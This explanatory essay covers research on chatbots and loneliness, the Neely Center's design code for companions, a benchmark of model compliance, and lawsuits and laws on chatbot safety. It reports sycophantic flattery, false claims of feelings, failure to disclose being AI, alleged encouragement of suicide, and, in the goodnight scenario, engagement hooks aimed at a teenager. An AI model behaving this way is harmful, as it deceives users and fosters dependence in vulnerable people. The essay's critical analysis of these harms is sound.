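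Repeated contact with a person may still work better. Li, Folk and colleagues compared daily texting with a supportive chatbot to daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. Texting the peer was better for loneliness, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The 2026 review notes that the human pairs had first met briefly face to face, which may have helped them.

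The British trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a pleasant chatbot can produce attachment without lasting benefit. For four weeks, 2,028 adults talked every weekday to one of five versions of a chatbot. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, yet people with the warm versions felt more sadness at the end of conversations and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their loneliness, anxiety and general well-being were no better than those of people with the cold versions.

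For every 23 people who got a warm version, about one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Most developers train on ratings from single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues draw a parallel with social media recommendations.

A November 2026 experiment complicates that parallel. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and saw more people in person. Their mood and wider well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers, but the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment.

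Of these people, 84.4% used AI most often for productivity, not company. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. The effect was no larger among those who usually spent more time with AI each day. A chatbot could therefore displace human contact simply by being useful, even if the company kept its promise not to optimize for time spent.

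None of these randomized trials lasted as long as the 12-month experiments that Motyl and his co-authors ask social media platforms to run in *Better Feeds*. AI companies could run trials of that length, since they already compare versions of their models.

### Minors and vulnerable users

Iyer's objection to relying on average effects applies to chatbots too. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. There is even less evidence on children, because the OpenAI–MIT and British trials recruited only adults.

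The best-known case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, including one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the product's design had made her son dependent, and that the chatbot had engaged him in sexual conversations and encouraged his death.

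AI Frontiers presents the encouragement as fact, but it is an allegation that no court has ruled on. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. A verdict for Garcia would have concerned only one boy and one product, so it would not have shown how often such harm occurs.

After the lawsuit, Character.AI began directing users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line and offered parents emails about their children's use. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit their daily chat time until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The decision was a precaution, not an admission of Garcia's claims or a research finding.

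Researchers could use the cutoff to compare the sleep, moods and friendships of 17-year-olds who lost the chats with those of 18-year-olds who kept them, before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect, because some teenagers will have lied about their age or moved to another app. It would need either Character.AI's records or a survey of young people about their own experiences, similar to the Neely Center's social media index, which covers adults.

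## Design rules for chatbots in codes, courts and laws, 2025 to 2026

Character.AI tried to protect minors by closing open-ended chat to them. The Neely Center would rather keep the chat and change how the chatbot behaves, and its Social AI Design Code sets out rules for this. Fast reported that by September 2025 the Center had presented its principles for companions to many of the major AI companies, more than a dozen civil society groups and several regulators. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prints the full code and tests how well current models follow it.

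Motyl does not appear to have helped write the code. *EUDAIMONIA* has six authors, including Fast and Iyer but not Motyl. When Fast announced the drafting in April 2025, he credited Motyl only with an analysis of social media users' politics. The code is the Center's work, though it applies the same kind of argument to chatbots that Motyl has made about feeds.

### What the code requires

The code applies the same three principles and ten requirements to companions, assistants and therapy bots. One reason for a single code is that people change how they use a chatbot. Huang and colleagues cite *Raine*, a lawsuit against OpenAI in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework, then confided in it and finally asked it for help in killing himself. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also found no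 meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and other chatbots that people happen to use for companionship.

Every requirement is a default that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play. It is unclear whether signing up for a companion app counts as asking.

The first principle is that a chatbot should be open about not being human. It should not introduce voice calls, surprise messages or push notifications unless an adult has asked for them, and it should avoid imitating human speech with hesitations, slang or phrases like "we humans". It should say it is not human when asked, and break character if the user shows signs of dependence. The harm is deception, since someone who believes they are talking to a sentient being may become attached to it, follow bad advice or put it ahead of the people in their life.

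The second principle protects relationships between people. A chatbot should not invent a life story, express feelings, or flatter and agree with the user more than a polite person would. It should encourage a lonely user to turn to other people instead of offering itself as a substitute. Psychologists have long found that people come to like those who confide in them, return their affection, agree with them and praise them. A chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn all four behaviors.

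The third principle concerns use that continues after it has stopped helping the user. It rules out cliffhangers, encouragement to come back, excessive notifications and intermittent rewards. It also requires products to support time limits users set for themselves.

Some of these rules have counterparts in the Center's social media code or in the Minnesota bill that drew on it:

| Rule for chatbots | Closest rule for social media | What changes |
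|---|---|---|
| Be open about not being human | None | New |
| No calls or messages unless an adult asks | Strangers cannot open a conversation | The unwanted contact comes from the product itself |
| No invented life or feelings | None | New |
| No flattery or undue agreement | Rank by quality, not engagement | Covers what the product writes, not what it ranks |
| Encourage relationships with people | None | New |
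| No hooks, excessive notifications or intermittent rewards | No endless feeds or autoplay on children's phones | Protects adults by default too |
| Support users' time limits | Put users' stated wishes first | Little |

The social media code calls for companies to publish their experiments, but the chatbot code does not. Outsiders can check a chatbot's replies against the code, but they cannot see which versions the company tested or why it chose the one it did.

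The Center drew on two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists and on conversations with safety staff at several leading AI companies. It also worked with attorneys involved in lawsuits over suicides and sexual conversations with chatbots. Huang and colleagues admit that these cases are too few to establish the risk statistically, but argue that companies commonly recall other products after only a few deaths linked to a design.

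The comparison with recalls justifies caution but is imperfect. When a crib traps a baby, investigators can usually see how it happened, whereas a suicide may have many causes. The research on liking was about people, though experiments on flattery and warmth suggest that chatbots can produce some of the same effects. Huang and colleagues do not claim that any single breach of the code harms a user.

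### A teenager says goodnight

Suppose a 15-year-old tells her companion app at 11:15 on a school night that she is going to sleep. The company has tested several replies to goodbyes and kept the one that led to the most further messages. The companion says it will miss her and has just remembered something about the boy she mentioned earlier. She asks what it is. Twenty minutes later she says goodnight again, and the app gives her one of the bonuses it hands out at random. At seven in the morning it sends her a notification saying it has been thinking about her.

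This app breaks the code by claiming feelings, hinting at a secret, giving random rewards and sending a message that no adult requested. Hints of this kind kept adults chatting longest in the study of goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues.

An app that followed the code would wish her goodnight and then send nothing overnight. If she had set an 11 o'clock limit, it would have reminded her then and helped her finish.

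The code is harder to apply if she adds that she can't sleep because her best friend has stopped talking to her. A bare "goodnight" would be unkind. The companion might reasonably spend ten minutes helping her decide what to say to her friend, and suggest that she also talk to a parent. That would keep her up far longer than the minute and a half that the most effective hint added in the study.

The main difficulty with banning engagement optimization is that people also use good products often, so time spent cannot be the test. The code's test is instead whether a tactic prolongs the chat beyond what the user asked for. This is a better test, but two reasonable reviewers could disagree on the result.

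Rules about particular features are easier to enforce. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits giving points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement, and an inspector could look for these in an app's software. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF prefers parental controls even for particular features, because a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another. It contrasts a tutor that celebrates an A on a test with a companion that acts sad when a child fails to log in. But controls only protect children whose parents use them, and few people change default settings. The companion's displays of sadness also seem like a bad default.

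The company must also know that the girl is 15, since an adult could choose the clingy version. Age checks can require people to provide identity documents or face scans, and ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) objects to companion bans partly for this reason. A company could reduce the problem by giving everyone the protective defaults and checking the ages of only those who want to turn them off. Those adults would still have to prove their age to use an app they may tell their most private thoughts.

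### How well current models comply

Huang and colleagues tested models against the code using messages drawn from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. They looked for opening messages that had led older models to break a requirement, and used other AI models to write more in the same style. This produced 969 messages and 3,147 checks, each testing whether a reply to a given message breaks a given requirement. They ran 26 models from six companies and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the replies. Using judges from two other companies hardly changed the ranking.

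| Model | Released | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

The researchers chose messages that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversation and are more useful for comparing models. xAI's Grok went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, so a company can change this behavior quickly, whether or not xAI was trying to follow the code. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models stayed at around 60%. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made no difference.

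The researchers also tested 16 models on 229 longer WildChat conversations, but they have not published which conversations they chose or how they labeled them. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest violation rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%. This suggests that the two models' improvement is not limited to the published questions.

Failing to disclose that they are AI was among the chatbots' most common breaches. Disclosure is required when users show signs of treating the chatbot as a real person. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on this requirement, and Claude Opus 5.5 did 16.3 percentage points worse than its predecessor.

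A low score on the benchmark does not show that a whole product is safe. The benchmark doesn't cover notifications or time limits, and it tested general-purpose models, not companion apps with their own characters and instructions. In January 2026, Fast criticized Grok for generating roughly 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, which this benchmark would not detect.

### What courts could order

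Court orders, unlike voluntary codes, are binding. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) advises courts and litigators on what such orders should contain. Its eight authors come from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the legal group Tech Justice Law and the Neely Center, which Iyer represents; Motyl is not among them. Tech Justice Law has represented plaintiffs in chatbot cases, so the advice comes from one side of the dispute, but it is based on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies in several industries.

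Chapman and colleagues argue that damages alone rarely change a profitable business. A New Mexico jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta for deceiving its users and putting children at risk, but a large company can absorb such a sum and keep the same design. They therefore want courts to prohibit features that contributed to the harm in a case, such as chatbot replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation. Where a ban for everyone would go too far, they want the court to require a safer default, such as starting minors with a version of the chatbot that does not mimic a human. Courts might also limit what a chatbot can remember between sessions.

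Settlements in other industries provide precedents. One with the e-cigarette maker JUUL limited how much a customer could buy, and one with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, required it to turn off voice and text chat for children by default. Chapman and colleagues do not generally recommend employee training, a common part of past settlements, because there is no evidence that it improves design. They also reject remedies that depend mainly on users' consent, since people stop paying attention to frequent requests.

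They propose that an independent monitor with the power to audit the company, and a senior compliance officer inside it, check compliance. The company would have to align its product goals and staff pay with the order, because a team that earns bonuses for daily use has a reason to look for ways around the rules. Courts should also require independently run surveys of users, a method Motyl has used in the Neely indices, and holdout experiments like those he and his co-authors proposed in *Better Feeds*. Both would supply evidence about a product's effects that the chatbot code does not require companies to publish.

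The proposals may soon matter to OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

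Chapman and colleagues' approach would tie each remedy to a harm in the case. If the states proved that ChatGPT encouraged delusions by agreeing with users, a court could require OpenAI to test new models for sycophancy and share the results with a monitor. If they proved only that OpenAI had exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, the court might just order more accurate marketing. OpenAI's defense also raises the question of whether its protections work for the teenagers who use them, which surveys and experiments could help answer.

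Companies may object that limits on a chatbot's replies violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Chapman and colleagues report that courts increasingly let cases proceed despite these defenses. In Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, the judge declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

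The Neely Center distinguishes what an algorithm expresses from what it does. In April 2025, Fast reported that a federal judge had upheld most of California's SB 976, which bars "addictive feeds" for minors without parental consent, and that supporters had cited the Center's research in the case. Iyer welcomed the ruling for focusing on how the algorithms function.

This distinction fits some of the chatbot rules better than others. Limits on notifications or random rewards don't restrict the opinions a chatbot can express, but a rule against flattery or declarations of love restricts its words, and a company could plausibly call that censorship. Protective defaults are easier to defend than bans because adults can still get the replies they want.

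### State and federal laws

California (SB 243) and New York (S3008C) both enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025, as UT Austin's *Top 4 Harmful Traits AI Companions* notes. Both require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, although California's general rule applies only where a reasonable person might be misled. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. In California, companies must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York requires companies to repeat the disclosure to adults as well. These laws cover part of the code's first principle but do not forbid flattery or invented feelings.

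The reminders may upset some people without telling them anything new. A widower who talks to a companion every evening probably knows that it is software, and he may feel rejected when it interrupts to remind him. Under the code's more selective version, a chatbot should break character when it detects signs of dependence, but users may be least able to cope with it then. Companies should test the wording and timing on people who are attached to their companions before using one script for everybody.

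States considered about 100 bills in 2026, 16 of which became law, according to Virginia's study. In June, New York's legislature unanimously passed S.9051, another bill on chatbot safety for young people. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it and complained that technology companies had killed or weakened similar bills in other states.

The Neely Center's principles have reached legislators partly through the Young People's Alliance, which cites them in its campaigns. The Alliance goes further than the code. According to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025), it joined Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and others in proposing that only adults have access to chatbots that build relationships with users or behave like humans.

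In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* reports that the bill has cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill covers chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can simulate friendship or other emotional interactions. Many general-purpose chatbots can do this when a user asks, so, as ITIF warns, the ban may cover far more products than legislators intend. A narrower definition, however, would miss a homework chatbot that a student comes to confide in.

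Other proposals avoid the problem by regulating features or behavior. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require a default setting for minors that keeps chatbots from acting like a person, which is close to the Neely approach. The People-First Chatbot Act, H.R. 9619, follows a model bill that legislators had already introduced in seven states, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*. EPIC, a privacy group that helped draft the model bill, says in *People-First Chatbot Bill* that it covers all chatbots and protects adults as well as children. The model bill restricts the use of personal data, including chat logs, for advertising and for manipulative companion features. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes a public health approach in which regulators could recall a dangerous companion instead of banning the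 whole category.

Any rule for adults has to allow for people who benefit from companions. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that about a third of older people feel isolated, and that brief chatbot conversations over a week eased loneliness, especially for those most isolated at the start. The code's adult override lets such people keep a warm companion. It also lets someone who is becoming dependent turn off the protections, so it would make sense for the app to check periodically whether the user still wants that setting.

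The federal government may still try to stop the states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws it considers "onerous". Fast objected that the order would undermine the laws that could hold companies accountable. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to win in court. The order also directs officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt lawful child safety protections. Rules for minors are therefore safer from federal interference than rules that also protect adults, such as those in the People-First model. Fast notes that states can also still act through product liability law and design standards.
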